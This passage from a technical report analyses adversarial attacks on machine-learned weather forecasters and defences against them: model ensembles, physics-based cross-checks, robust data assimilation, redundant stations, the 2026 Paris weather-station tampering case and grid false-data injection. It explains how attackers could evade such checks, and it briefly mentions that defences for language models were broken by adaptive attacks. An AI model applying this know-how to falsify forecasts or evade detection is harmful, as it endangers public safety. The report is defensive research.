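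Five models with unrelated weaknesses would triple the noise needed for a false extreme of wind or temperature, from 0.08% to 0.24%, which is still just inside the attacker's budget. The ideal variance test would then catch 76% of attacks, as in the adversarial training example. If half of the effect transfers between any two models, as it did from GenCast to GraphCast, the attacker needs only 0.12% noise and the test catches about 12% of attacks. This estimate may slightly understate the protection an ensemble gives, because the attack had little rain left to remove in GenCast, which made the share that transferred look larger than it was.

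Other studies have found both lower and higher transfer between models. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) used knowledge of the weather that followed to adjust GraphCast's starting states and improve its forecasts. An attack uses the same kind of search with the opposite goal. Over 732 starting times, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error after ten days by 86% on average. When the same states were used in Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the average reduction peaked at 21% on day four. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, the two models had benefited about equally, so measuring transfer on a few examples can be misleading.

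The starting state that Hakim and Agrawal found for Hurricane Fiona transferred almost completely between two versions of NeuralGCM. In the coarse version used for the search, the storm's central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 without the changes. In a version with four times the resolution and a different learned component, it fell to 929. The two versions share an equation solver, which probably helped. The search also penalised noise that dies away within the first hour of the forecast, so it favoured large-scale changes that any good model should respond to.

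*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), by the same two researchers as the GraphCast study, shows how to search with two models. The program finds a change to the starting state that improves GraphCast's forecast, runs Pangu-Weather from the changed state, and keeps the change only if that forecast improves too. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. Part of the reduction may have come from GraphCast gaining less from the new starting states, because the program was also adjusting GraphCast's weights, which an attacker cannot do. But an attacker could use the same check to keep only changes that strengthen a false storm in both models. The attacker would need to run the second model, but would not need to calculate how its forecast responds to each input value.

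Keeping one model secret would prevent that check, but not necessarily the attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images that were optimised against several public image-recognition models at once and also fooled commercial AI systems whose weights are secret. Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *BadWorld* (2026) tested two models that generate video of a virtual world. Perturbations built for the first visibly degraded the second, but those built for the second hardly affected the first. The likely reason is that the two models take images of different sizes, and resizing damaged the perturbation's fine detail. Different grids might give weather models some protection in the same way, at least against attacks that rely on the finest patterns.

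### Ensemble defences in image recognition

Ensembles have been used for longer to defend image classifiers, and they have worked best against attackers who did not know about them. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on perturbations built for other, fixed models, so the method uses several models during training but only one afterwards. The classifier became much more resistant to perturbations transferred from unfamiliar models. Attackers with access to its weights could still fool it, and later transfer attacks also reduced its accuracy.

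In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues examined combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. One combination joined three tampered-image detectors with unrelated designs. An attacker who knew about all three could still find a perturbation that passed every one, and it did not have to be much larger than before.

Diversity training is meant to create those differences. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together to agree on the right label but differ on the less likely ones. The ensemble withstood the attacks in their tests. A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated it with a longer and better-tuned search. Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers 13 published defences, three of which combined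 several networks. All 13 failed, although most of their developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

More recent defences have also been broken. A 2024 design combined the internal layers of a single network at several image resolutions, and its developers reported strong results. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that the design's randomness and its way of combining layers had mainly made the gradients useless to ordinary attacks. On one standard data set, an adapted attack reduced accuracy on perturbed images from 62% to 4%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%.

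Testing models one at a time can also make them seem more robust than they are. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compares eight classifiers for use in voting. Some looked robust when an attacker could only query them directly, but none fully resisted perturbations transferred from the others. One defence in the study, barrier zones, accepts an answer only if several models agree on it. A forecasting centre has less freedom to withhold an answer, because it has to publish a forecast even when its models disagree.

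Many of these failures came from weak testing rather than from anything specific to images, so a weather ensemble needs a harder test than perturbations designed for one of its members. The diversity method does not transfer directly to weather forecasting. Classifiers can disagree about unlikely labels without losing accuracy, but a weather forecast has no such labels, and rewarding models for different forecasts would make some of them less accurate.

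### Why weather models may fail alike

Developers train most machine-learned weather models on more than 40 years of ERA5 data, according to Adamov and colleagues, and the models differ mainly in network design.

An experiment with images suggests why the training data that an ensemble's models share could matter more than their different designs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained only on these images recognised many ordinary images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the label in that data set, although people don't notice them. Any model trained on the same data is likely to learn the same patterns, and an attacker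 can use them against all such models.

ERA5 could contain similar patterns. It comes from a single assimilation system, whose errors remain in the analysis where observations are sparse. A network can reduce its training error by learning these patterns along with the behaviour of the real atmosphere. ECMWF's AIFS had trouble with the new type of analysis in 2026, which suggests that it had learned some of them.

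Machine-learned models share some of their errors on untampered data. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) compares GraphCast and Pangu-Weather during four American heatwaves. In one, both models predicted temperatures that were too low, and Pangu-Weather's error was much larger. In another, their errors were similar in size but opposite in direction. Such comparisons are only a rough guide to how models behave under attack, because two models can make different errors on untampered data and still respond similarly to an optimised perturbation.

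Training some members on other data, such as NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis, might help. MERRA-2 is produced with a different model and assimilation system, but it draws on many of the same observations. A model that forecasts directly from observations would differ in both its input and its training. Neither change would help against a perturbation that describes a plausible atmosphere. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) reports that optimised perturbations grew in much the same way in the machine-learned model FuXi and in a physics-based model.

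### Experiments still to be done

Researchers have attacked GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet, but almost always one at a time. *FABLE* leaves attacks made without access to the model for future work, and Arif and colleagues tested only FourCastNet. No one has published an attack designed to fool several global weather models together, or a test of whether tampering that produces a false hurricane or heatwave in one model also produces it in another. It is also unknown whether attacks transfer from GraphCast back to GenCast, and what effect training on different reanalyses has.

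Adamov and colleagues ran seven machine-learned models within a single software framework, so testing them all on the same altered state would take little extra programming. Two of the seven, AIFS and AIFS ENS, have largely the same design but were trained separately. Comparing how well alterations transfer between these two with how well they transfer to GraphCast or Aurora would help separate the effect of the design from that of the data.

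A joint attack on three models would show how much noise is needed to move their median, which is the most important number for this defence. It would take roughly three times as much computation as an attack on one model of similar size, which a university group could manage. Measuring how often disagreement between models would raise a false alarm is even easier, since it requires only archived forecasts.

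## Checking against a physics-based forecast

A physics-based model responds to its starting state mainly according to equations, so a perturbation that exploits a pattern in the networks' shared training data should affect it less. That makes it a more independent check than another network. But both kinds of forecast often start from the same analysis, and nobody appears to have tested whether an attack designed for a network also works on a physics-based model.

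### The proposal and two objections

Imgrund and colleagues discuss the simplest version of this check. A centre relies on its machine-learned forecast for everyday weather and consults a physics-based one whenever the first shows an extreme event. The centre keeps most of the machine-learned model's speed and accuracy, and it acts on a false hurricane only if the hurricane appears in both forecasts.

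Imgrund and colleagues consider checking against a physics-based forecast inadequate. If an attacker hides a real storm, the machine-learned forecast looks ordinary and nobody consults the physics-based one. If the attacker invents a storm, the two forecasts may disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Machine-learned models have predicted some extremes earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones, so a centre that always trusted the physics-based forecast would discard some of its best warnings.

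A check against the physics-based forecast misses hidden storms only if the centre waits for an alarm before looking at that forecast. Large centres already run both physics-based and machine-learned forecasts, and ECMWF has an ensemble of each kind. *AICON* (2026) describes another global machine-learned model in operational use. A centre that runs both continuously can look for storms that appear in either forecast but not the other. If someone had perturbed the observations to hide Cyclone Amphan from GenCast, the storm would still have appeared in the physics-based forecast, unless the perturbation worked on that model too.

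The comparison depends on centres continuing to pay for the physics-based system. Machine-learned forecasts are so much cheaper that centres will be under pressure to drop it. For now, ECMWF also needs its physics-based model for data assimilation. An organisation that runs only a machine-learned model would have to get the physics-based forecast from a centre.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a machine-learned model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a numerical one, since it may forecast the weather in a different way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, but it also lists an inability to predict unprecedented extremes among the known failures of machine-learned models. The direction of the disagreement therefore gives a forecaster some information. It is more suspicious for a network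 to predict a record storm that is absent from the physics-based forecast than to miss one. The false extremes in the GenCast experiment were near-records by design, so they are the more suspicious kind.

Sharing an analysis further limits the check, because tampered observations then reach both models. Comparing the forecasts can reveal only that the models respond differently to the analysis, not that the analysis is false. If the physics-based model responds to the tampering in the same way as the network, both forecasts show the false storm, and their agreement makes it more convincing. Some ensembles also share perturbations. Adamov and colleagues, for example, started some of their machine-learned members from the perturbed analyses of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

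### Why some perturbations grow

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state grow. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages of growth for very small errors. The errors first grow extremely fast in areas of convection, where moist air rises and forms storms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match in two forecasts that started almost identically. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then spread the differences. Finally, the differences grow in the large-scale flow until, after about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable. The errors in today's analyses are large enough to start in the last stage, where they double in about a day.

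How fast a perturbation grows also depends on its pattern. Over a short period, a forecast model changes a small perturbation δ approximately as a matrix M would, so the difference in the forecast is Mδ. The growth factor is

‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

The pattern with the largest growth factor is the leading singular vector. Each later singular vector grows fastest among the patterns at right angles to all the earlier ones. ECMWF adds singular vectors to the starting states of its physics-based ensemble so that the members spread out in the directions where the forecast is most uncertain.

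An attacker usually wants something narrower than overall growth, such as more wind over one city. If g is the gradient of that wind speed with respect to the starting state, a small perturbation δ changes the wind speed by about g·δ. For a given size, the perturbation that increases the wind speed most has the same pattern as g. For a network, standard software calculates g automatically. For a physics-based model, meteorologists use an adjoint model, which traces the effect back from the forecast to the starting state.

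Let p be the corresponding gradient in the physics-based model. If an attacker uses g to design a perturbation, the share of its effect that carries over to the physics-based forecast is

c · ‖p‖ / ‖g‖

where c is again the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The check works well if the gradients point in different directions, or if the network is much too sensitive. It fails if they match.

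The two forecasts might not match partly because of dynamical balance. Away from the equator, large-scale winds and pressure differences nearly balance each other because the Earth rotates. If tampered observations change the starting temperature or pressure without a matching change in the wind, a physics-based model radiates much of the mismatch away as waves, and the perturbation can fade within hours. A network has no equation that forces this adjustment, although it may have learned something similar from past weather.

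### Error growth in the two kinds of model

Selz and Craig first compared machine-learned and physics-based models in 2023, using Pangu-Weather. According to LMU Munich, where they did part of this work, small errors grew very slowly in the network, with no sign of the butterfly effect. Anyone relying on the network would have greatly overestimated how predictable the atmosphere is.

Their 2026 study tests whether newer models changed this. They took five perturbed starting states for 26 June 2021 from ECMWF's assimilation ensemble and shrank the perturbations to 0.1% of their normal size. They then ran six machine-learned models, including GenCast, GraphCast and Aurora, and compared them with ICON, a physics-based model, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 kilometres.

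In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of the differences between ensemble members grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast and, to a lesser extent, GenCast showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. The early growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on CPUs instead of GPUs. Larger networks and new designs had not corrected this difference from ICON.

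Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the cause to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. Pangu-Weather has separate versions with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and they ran each one continuously. The shorter the step, the more the growth of small errors resembled that in ICON. But the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps. A developer who restored this physical behaviour might therefore lose the accuracy that makes the model worth using.

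The later growth of errors probably matters more for a check against tampering. After about 48 hours, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models that Selz and Craig tested. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found similar growth in machine-learned and physics-based models when the initial perturbations were large. The rapid early growth dominates only when errors are below about 10% of their current size.

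The attack on GenCast falls below that limit. At the full budget, its perturbation is 0.25%, 5% or 7% of the natural error, depending on which of the three readings of the noise level is right. A physics-based model would therefore add some fast-growing small-scale differences that a network lacks. These would scatter the forecast a little but would not necessarily cancel a large-scale pattern that pushes the wind in the direction the attacker wants. Selz and Craig used scaled-down samples of ordinary error, so their results don't show how either kind of model responds to an optimised pattern.

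Ordinary growth cannot explain the attack's strength. A perturbation 5% the size of the natural error would reach only 20% of that size after two days if it doubled daily, yet the attack produced hurricane-force winds in that time. It must have used patterns that grow unusually fast, combined many small effects at one place, or exploited flaws in the network, and only the last would be specific to GenCast.

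### Real sensitivity and model-specific sensitivity

Suppose a slightly stronger jet stream really would turn a storm towards a city. If an attacker fakes that change in the observations, a good physics-based model that uses them will produce the same false forecast. If the response is instead an artefact of training, it is specific to one network or to several with similar training, and a physics-based model will not share it.

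Evidence suggests that networks learn much of the atmosphere's real sensitivity to initial conditions. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports fast-growing patterns in Pangu-Weather that make dynamical sense and grow from the start of the forecast. The method runs the forecast model repeatedly from perturbed states and needs no gradient or adjoint. A centre could therefore use it on both its machine-learned and physics-based models and compare the patterns, but an attacker could do the same.

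Researchers have also compared a network's gradients with those of a physics-based adjoint for cyclone Xynthia. CW3E announced the study in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) includes maps showing how temperature, moisture and wind in each model's starting state affect the wind's energy over the Bay of Biscay. Selz and Craig cite the Xynthia study to support their view that most machine-learned models reproduce the fastest-growing large-scale patterns.

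In comparisons like this, the two systems differ in resolution and in the processes they represent, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean the network learned something false. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided this problem by using a much simpler system, a two-dimensional fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on simulations of the fluid and compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint of the same simulation.

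All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps, but their gradients were far less alike. The table gives the approximate averages that Chen and colleagues found for a 20-step forecast of the temperature in a small region. The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies the formula above using the relative strength of the gradients worked out from the other two columns.

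| Network | Cosine between the gradients | Relative error of the network's gradient | Estimated share of an attack's effect that carries over to the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.8 | 0.6 | about 100% |
| AFNO | 0.5 | 1.4 | about 30% |
| FNO | 0.3 | close to 2 | about 15% |
| Swin Transformer | 0.3 | close to 2 | about 15% |

The estimates are rough because they combine averages, and the real atmosphere is far more complicated than this fluid. They still show why a centre cannot judge from accuracy scores how useful the check will be. The Swin Transformer had the second-lowest forecast error, yet most of the effect of an attack on it would disappear in the simulation. An attack on IFactFormer-RB, the most accurate network, would work about equally well on the network and the simulation. The better a network learns the real sensitivities, the less a physics-based check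 adds, because the perturbations that still work against the network would mislead any good model.

Experiments with two networks suggest that optimisation can find many sensitivities that are specific to one model. Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes to the starting state that improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. In the first, five-day stage of the search, 17% of the proposed changes met this test, while 45% improved only GraphCast's forecast.

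Passing this test doesn't prove that a change is physically real, since the two networks may share errors. A physics-based model such as ICON would be a stricter check, but ICON is publicly available, so an attacker could run it on each promising perturbation and keep the ones that produce the false storm in both models. A few hundred runs at coarse resolution would take far more computing than the original attack, but a state could run them.

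### Would the known attacks survive?

The little published research on the structure of attack perturbations suggests that some would weaken in a physics-based model. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* reports that the changes Imgrund and colleagues' attack made to remove rain were largest in the upper atmosphere. Conditions there can affect intense rain by making the air more or less stable, but usually not enough to stop a downpour.

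The resulting forecasts also looked odd. In the cases from India and Mozambique, the rain almost completely disappeared from the target area without increasing nearby. The guided perturbations instead moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas. They changed temperature most near the ground and wind most at middle levels. Late in the noise removal, the original attack moved GenCast's internal values sharply away from those for real weather, while under guidance they stayed closer.

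This evidence makes the original attack look more model-specific than the guided one, but it doesn't show what either would do in a physics-based model. The researchers who designed the guided method leave that test to future work. They explain that it is difficult because the two kinds of system prepare their input differently and a physics-based model needs a balanced starting state. A perturbation might fade in such a model because it exploited a flaw in GenCast, or merely because someone inserted it without rebalancing the other variables.

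No published test appears to have fed an attack on a machine-learned forecaster into a physics-based model. The nearest evidence is the comparison in the previous section, where optimised perturbations grew similarly in FuXi and in a physics-based model, but those perturbations were not attacks with a small noise budget.

A useful experiment would be to run ICON from the same analysis with no perturbation, with the GenCast perturbation, with a balanced version of it, and with random noise of the same size. Imgrund and colleagues have published their code, and each run would need to cover only two days. If the balanced perturbation produced the false storm in ICON, the check would offer little protection. If only GenCast showed the storm, the next step would be to try an attack that tests candidate perturbations against ICON.

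Real tampering might be harder to expose than the tampering in such an experiment, because it has to pass through assimilation. Assimilation produces an analysis that largely obeys the physics, and it would probably remove many of the unbalanced patterns that a physics-based model would otherwise reject. This would weaken the attack, but what remained would be more likely to affect both forecasts.

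Looking for strange storms in the machine-learned forecast isn't a reliable substitute for comparing it with a physics-based one. The unrealistic gradients that Froelich and Engelke found in GraphCast's attacked cyclone forecasts also appeared in a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to show finer detail. A physics-based forecast with a sharp, well-formed cyclone would make the contrast obvious. But Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that cyclones in untampered machine-learned forecasts also depart from the expected balance between wind and pressure, especially near the centre, so a badly formed storm may be normal for that model.

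### How many alarms would be real

Even if no attack affected the physics-based model, most disagreements would have causes other than tampering. In an invented example, a centre compares its two forecasts for a region twice a day, and someone tampers with one forecast in 10,000, or about one every 14 years. Without tampering, the forecasts disagree about an extreme event 5% of the time. The comparison exposes 90% of attacks.

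Out of 10,000 forecasts, the centre would expect 0.9 alarms from tampering and 500 from ordinary disagreement between the two forecasts. Only about one alarm in 560 would be real. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes with the assumptions.

| How often someone tampers | Honest disagreement in 1% of forecasts | Honest disagreement in 5% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 forecast in 100 | 48% | 15% |
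| 1 forecast in 1,000 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 1 forecast in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Catching every attack instead of 90% would hardly change these numbers. Reducing the honest disagreements would help much more, for example by raising the alarm only for near-record storms that appear in the machine-learned forecast alone. A second, independent test would also help. If it confirmed 90% of the attacks that the first test caught but only 5% of the honest disagreements, the share of alarms that were real in the table's worst case would rise from 0.2% to about 3%.

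A disagreement between the machine-learned and physics-based forecasts is very weak evidence of an attack, but a forecaster can use it without proving tampering. The immediate decision is whether to warn people, and conflicting forecasts are a good reason to look more closely, whatever the cause.

### What to do when the forecasts disagree

A sensible next step is to start one centre's model from another centre's analysis. Vonich and Hakim describe these transplant experiments, which researchers use to find out whether an error comes from the analysis or the model. In earlier experiments, errors that varied from case to case mostly came from the analysis, while persistent biases came from the model. A centre that records the persistent differences between its models can discount them before raising an alarm.

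If the machine-learned forecast shows a hurricane and the physics-based one doesn't, staff can rerun the network from another centre's analysis in minutes. If the hurricane disappears, something in the first analysis probably caused it, and staff can look for the observations responsible. If it remains, the network is the more likely cause, unless both analyses contain the same error or the same false data. The other centre will usually have run its own physics-based model from its own analysis, so staff can compare that forecast too without running another model.

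AIFS became less accurate when ECMWF first gave it a new type of analysis, so a storm could also disappear from the forecast because the network handles unfamiliar input badly. The test needs to be run routinely in ordinary weather to show how often that happens.

Forecasters can also calculate which parts of the analysis the forecast hurricane depends on. If small changes far from any plausible source of the storm have a large effect on it, that suggests a flaw in the network. If the hurricane depends on a plausible source, the forecast could still be false, because an attacker may have faked that source, but staff will know which measurements to check first.

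Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to issue a warning. Suppose one forecast gives the hurricane a 40% chance, the other gives it 0%, and the centre weights them equally. The combined probability is 20%. That justifies cheap precautions, such as the heatwave preparations that are worthwhile above 5%, but not an evacuation that is worthwhile only above, say, 33%.

With this rule, an attacker who fools only the machine-learned forecast cannot prevent the cheap precautions by hiding a storm, but can still trigger them, though not the evacuation, by inventing one. If the storm is forecast to be several days away, the centre can prepare for an evacuation and wait for the next analysis before ordering it, so the attacker has to tamper with the observations again.

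## Redundant observations and robust assimilation

A forecasting centre can also limit the damage before any model makes a forecast, because the analysis combines each observation with many others. This redundancy protects well against a few badly wrong readings but much less against small changes to many readings. Nobody has measured how much of an attack like the one on GenCast would get through assimilation.

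### How assimilation weighs its sources

Assimilation software looks for the atmospheric state x that makes this cost as small as possible:

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

The first term measures how far x departs from the short earlier forecast, x_b, and the second how far it departs from the observations, y. The function H calculates what each instrument would have measured if x were true, such as the radiation a satellite would have recorded. In ECMWF's version, H also runs the physics-based model forward to the time of each reading.

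The matrices B and R describe the expected errors of the earlier forecast and of the observations, including how errors at different places are correlated. Multiplying by their inverses works like dividing by the error variance, so x can depart further from an imprecise source for the same penalty. B also spreads corrections from one point to others. If the earlier forecast tends to be too warm at two neighbouring points at once, a reading colder than the forecast at one of them lowers the estimate at both.

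The best estimate of a single quantity at a single place is an average of the sources, each weighted in proportion to one divided by its error variance. Suppose the earlier forecast is 10°C with a variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a variance of 4. The thermometer gets a fifth of the weight, and the estimate is 10.4°C.

If a source has 1% of the weight in an estimate and an attacker adds a false shift b to it, the estimate moves by 0.01b. A false shift of 5°C causes an error of 0.05°C. To move the estimate by a whole degree, the attacker would have to add 100°C, which any quality check would reject. But ten such sources with the same false shift move the estimate by 0.1b, and the formula itself doesn't limit the error a single source can cause, because doubling the shift always doubles the error.

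### The spikes at Paris Charles de Gaulle

Neighbouring stations can expose a false reading at one place, as a case in Paris in April 2026 showed. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature at Charles de Gaulle Airport jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April. On the evening of 15 April, it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. Each spike set the station's highest temperature of the day, which the betting site Polymarket used to settle bets on the weather in Paris. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million.

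One trader staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The stake was about 20 times the trader's usual bet. Accounts differ on whether the trader bet on a high of 22°C or against a high of 18°C. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

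Outsiders raised the alarm first. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged both spikes. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was watching the station because his firm certifies weather insurance, also gave a warning. Météo-France, the national weather service, then inspected the station and filed a police complaint. It told DL News that the complaint rested on physical findings on an instrument as well as on the sensor data. People on internet forums suggested a hair dryer or a lighter, but nobody had confirmed the method when these reports appeared.

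Redundant stations exposed the suspected tampering but did not prevent the payouts, because the bets depended on one instrument. The alert on 6 April did not stop the second spike nine days later. On 19 April Polymarket switched to another single station, at Paris-Le Bourget Airport. If it had used the median of three stations, a spike at one would have been almost worthless.

A forecasting centre would also have needed neighbouring observations to reject a false jump of 5°C. If a reading and the earlier forecast each have a typical error of 1°C, the expected gap between them is 1.4°C, and a rejection limit of five standard deviations allows gaps of up to 7°C. The centre would flag the jump but would not normally reject it.

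### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The choice of average determines how much a false reading matters. Suppose seven neighbouring stations read 16.4, 16.6, 16.8, 16.9, 17.0, 17.2 and 17.5°C. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other five. One attacker, as in Paris, adds 5°C at a single station, the one that reads 16.9°C. Another adds 0.3°C at each of the three middle stations.

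| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 16.91°C | 16.90°C | 16.9°C |
| One station raised by 5°C | 17.63°C | 17.02°C | 17.0°C |
| Three stations raised by 0.3°C | 17.04°C | 17.08°C | 17.2°C |

The spike barely moves the median and the trimmed mean. Against the small coordinated change, the ordinary mean does best and the median moves by the full 0.3°C.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of inputs an attacker must corrupt to push an estimator arbitrarily far from the truth. With seven stations, one false reading is enough for the mean, two for a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest readings, and four for the median. In a large set of readings, the breakdown point is close to zero for the mean, the share cut from each end for a trimmed mean, and one half for the median.

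A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid large shifts anyway. Suppose someone tampers with 1% of a large, normally distributed set of readings. Shifting them by 50 standard deviations moves the mean by 0.5 standard deviations and the median by only 0.013. Shifting them by half a standard deviation moves the mean by 0.0050 and the median by 0.0048. For small shifts, the median therefore has almost no advantage, and its random error is about 25% larger than the mean's.

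### What centres do about outliers

The simplest method is a neighbour check. The software estimates each reading from those around it and rejects the reading if the difference is too large. This would catch someone heating one airport's thermometer with a hair dryer, but a false pattern that changes gradually from place to place can pass. If stations stand 100 kilometres apart and an attacker creates a warm patch that rises smoothly to 1°C over 500 kilometres, neighbouring stations disagree by only about 0.2°C more than usual. The attacker would need access to many stations or to the computers that collect their reports.

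Two other methods change the cost function. Andersson and Järvinen (1999), in *Variational quality control*, assume that each reading has a small chance of being grossly wrong. As the software searches for the best state, it keeps recalculating that chance from the gap between the reading and the current estimate, and reduces the reading's weight accordingly. A reading can regain its weight if other observations move the estimate towards it.

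The Huber norm, which Tavolato and Isaksen (2015) describe in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control in the ECMWF 4D-Var*, is gentler. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between an observation and the model's value until the gap reaches a set size, then grows linearly, so an outlier's pull stops growing but doesn't disappear. This is useful in a violent storm, when correct readings can lie far from an earlier forecast that missed the storm.

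The table shows a reading's weight under each method, relative to its weight in the ordinary cost function. The illustrative settings are a 1% chance of gross error, spread evenly over five standard deviations either way, and a Huber norm that switches from quadratic to linear at 1.5 standard deviations.

| Gap, in standard deviations | Huber norm | Variational quality control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.7% |
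| 1 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 81% |
| 4 | 38% | 12% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.1% |

A reading shifted by half a standard deviation usually still falls in the range where both methods give it almost full weight. Lowering the thresholds would not help much, because it would also reduce the weight of a large share of untampered readings and make each day's analysis worse.

Bias correction deals with small, persistent errors. Satellite instruments often read slightly too warm or too cold, so the software estimates each instrument's bias along with the weather and subtracts that bias from the readings. Alone, this procedure could gradually adjust all the satellite readings to agree with the forecast model's errors. Centres prevent this by anchoring the correction to instruments they trust without correction, such as weather balloons and receivers that measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals.

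If an attacker made one satellite read 0.5°C too warm everywhere, the correction would gradually remove most of the shift, provided that enough anchors did not show it. But the attack on GenCast uses changes that average zero for each variable, warm in some places and cold in others, so removing an instrument's average error leaves them intact. Real corrections also vary with the viewing angle and the state of the air, which might remove a little more. The anchors are also a weak point, because the software could mistake a false shift in them for a bias in the satellites and spread it through the corrected data.

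### How many false sources redundancy can withstand

Control engineers have worked out exactly when redundancy is enough. In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) consider a system that follows linear equations. An attacker controls up to q of its sensors and can make them report anything. The defender knows the equations but not which sensors the attacker controls.

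They proved that the defender can always recover the true state from a series of readings if and only if every difference between two states affects more than 2q sensors at some point in the series. To see why 2q sensors are not enough, suppose that only 2q sensors give different readings in a calm state and a stormy one. If the truth is calm, the attacker can make q of them report a storm. If the truth is stormy, the attacker can make the other q report calm. The readings are the same in both cases, so no method can tell which state is true.

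With five thermometers measuring the same temperature, the defender can tolerate two false ones, the same number the median tolerates. One false reading is enough to defeat a defender who has only two thermometers, because the defender can see that they disagree but not which is wrong. Because the result covers a series of readings, a sensor can help without measuring the quantity directly. For example, a satellite image of clouds this afternoon may carry information about high-altitude wind that moved them this morning, even if no instrument measured that wind.

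The guarantee holds even if the q false sensors coordinate, but it fails if an attacker controls more than q sensors, and correlated sources make that easy. All the readings from one satellite pass through the same electronics, so the defender cannot count a thousand of them as a thousand independent sensors. Several satellites may also share a ground station or processing software. If an intruder breaks into a ground station that handles ten satellites, the data from all ten may be false at once.

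The basic result also assumes exact measurements. When untampered sensors have random errors, a defender can recover the state only to within an error that depends on the noise. Tampering smaller than the noise, such as the perturbations in the GenCast attack, may remain in the estimate.

#### Evidence from power grids

Grid operators face a similar problem. They estimate the voltages and flows across a network from thousands of meters by minimising something like the second term of J. They then look for readings that differ greatly from the values the estimate implies. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Yao Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how to get around this check.

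The meter readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the true state of the grid, H converts that state into readings, and e is meter error. An attacker who wants to move the estimate of x by c adds Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves by exactly c and the readings it implies move by Hc, so the differences between the reported and implied readings stay the same. For example, if one meter records 100 megawatts entering a line and another records 100 leaving it, changing both to 110 creates no contradiction. The attack worked on simulated grids with up to 300 connection points.

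The attacker has to know H and control every meter that the false state would affect. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, found that protecting a well-chosen set of meters, one for each unknown in the state, makes every such attack detectable. That is feasible for a grid with a few hundred unknowns, but a weather analysis has millions.

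Weather centres also have the earlier forecast, an additional source that this simple grid estimate lacks. Even if a false state agrees with all the altered readings, the first term of J penalises it for departing from the earlier forecast. But this penalty is weak for small changes that resemble ordinary forecast errors.

#### A trimmed mean in temperature forecasting

Chichifoi and colleagues (2025) tested a trimmed mean in weather forecasting, but applied it to training updates rather than observations. In federated learning, several institutions each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the changes in its weights to a server, which averages them. The researchers trained a model of European surface temperature this way and let some participants falsify their data.

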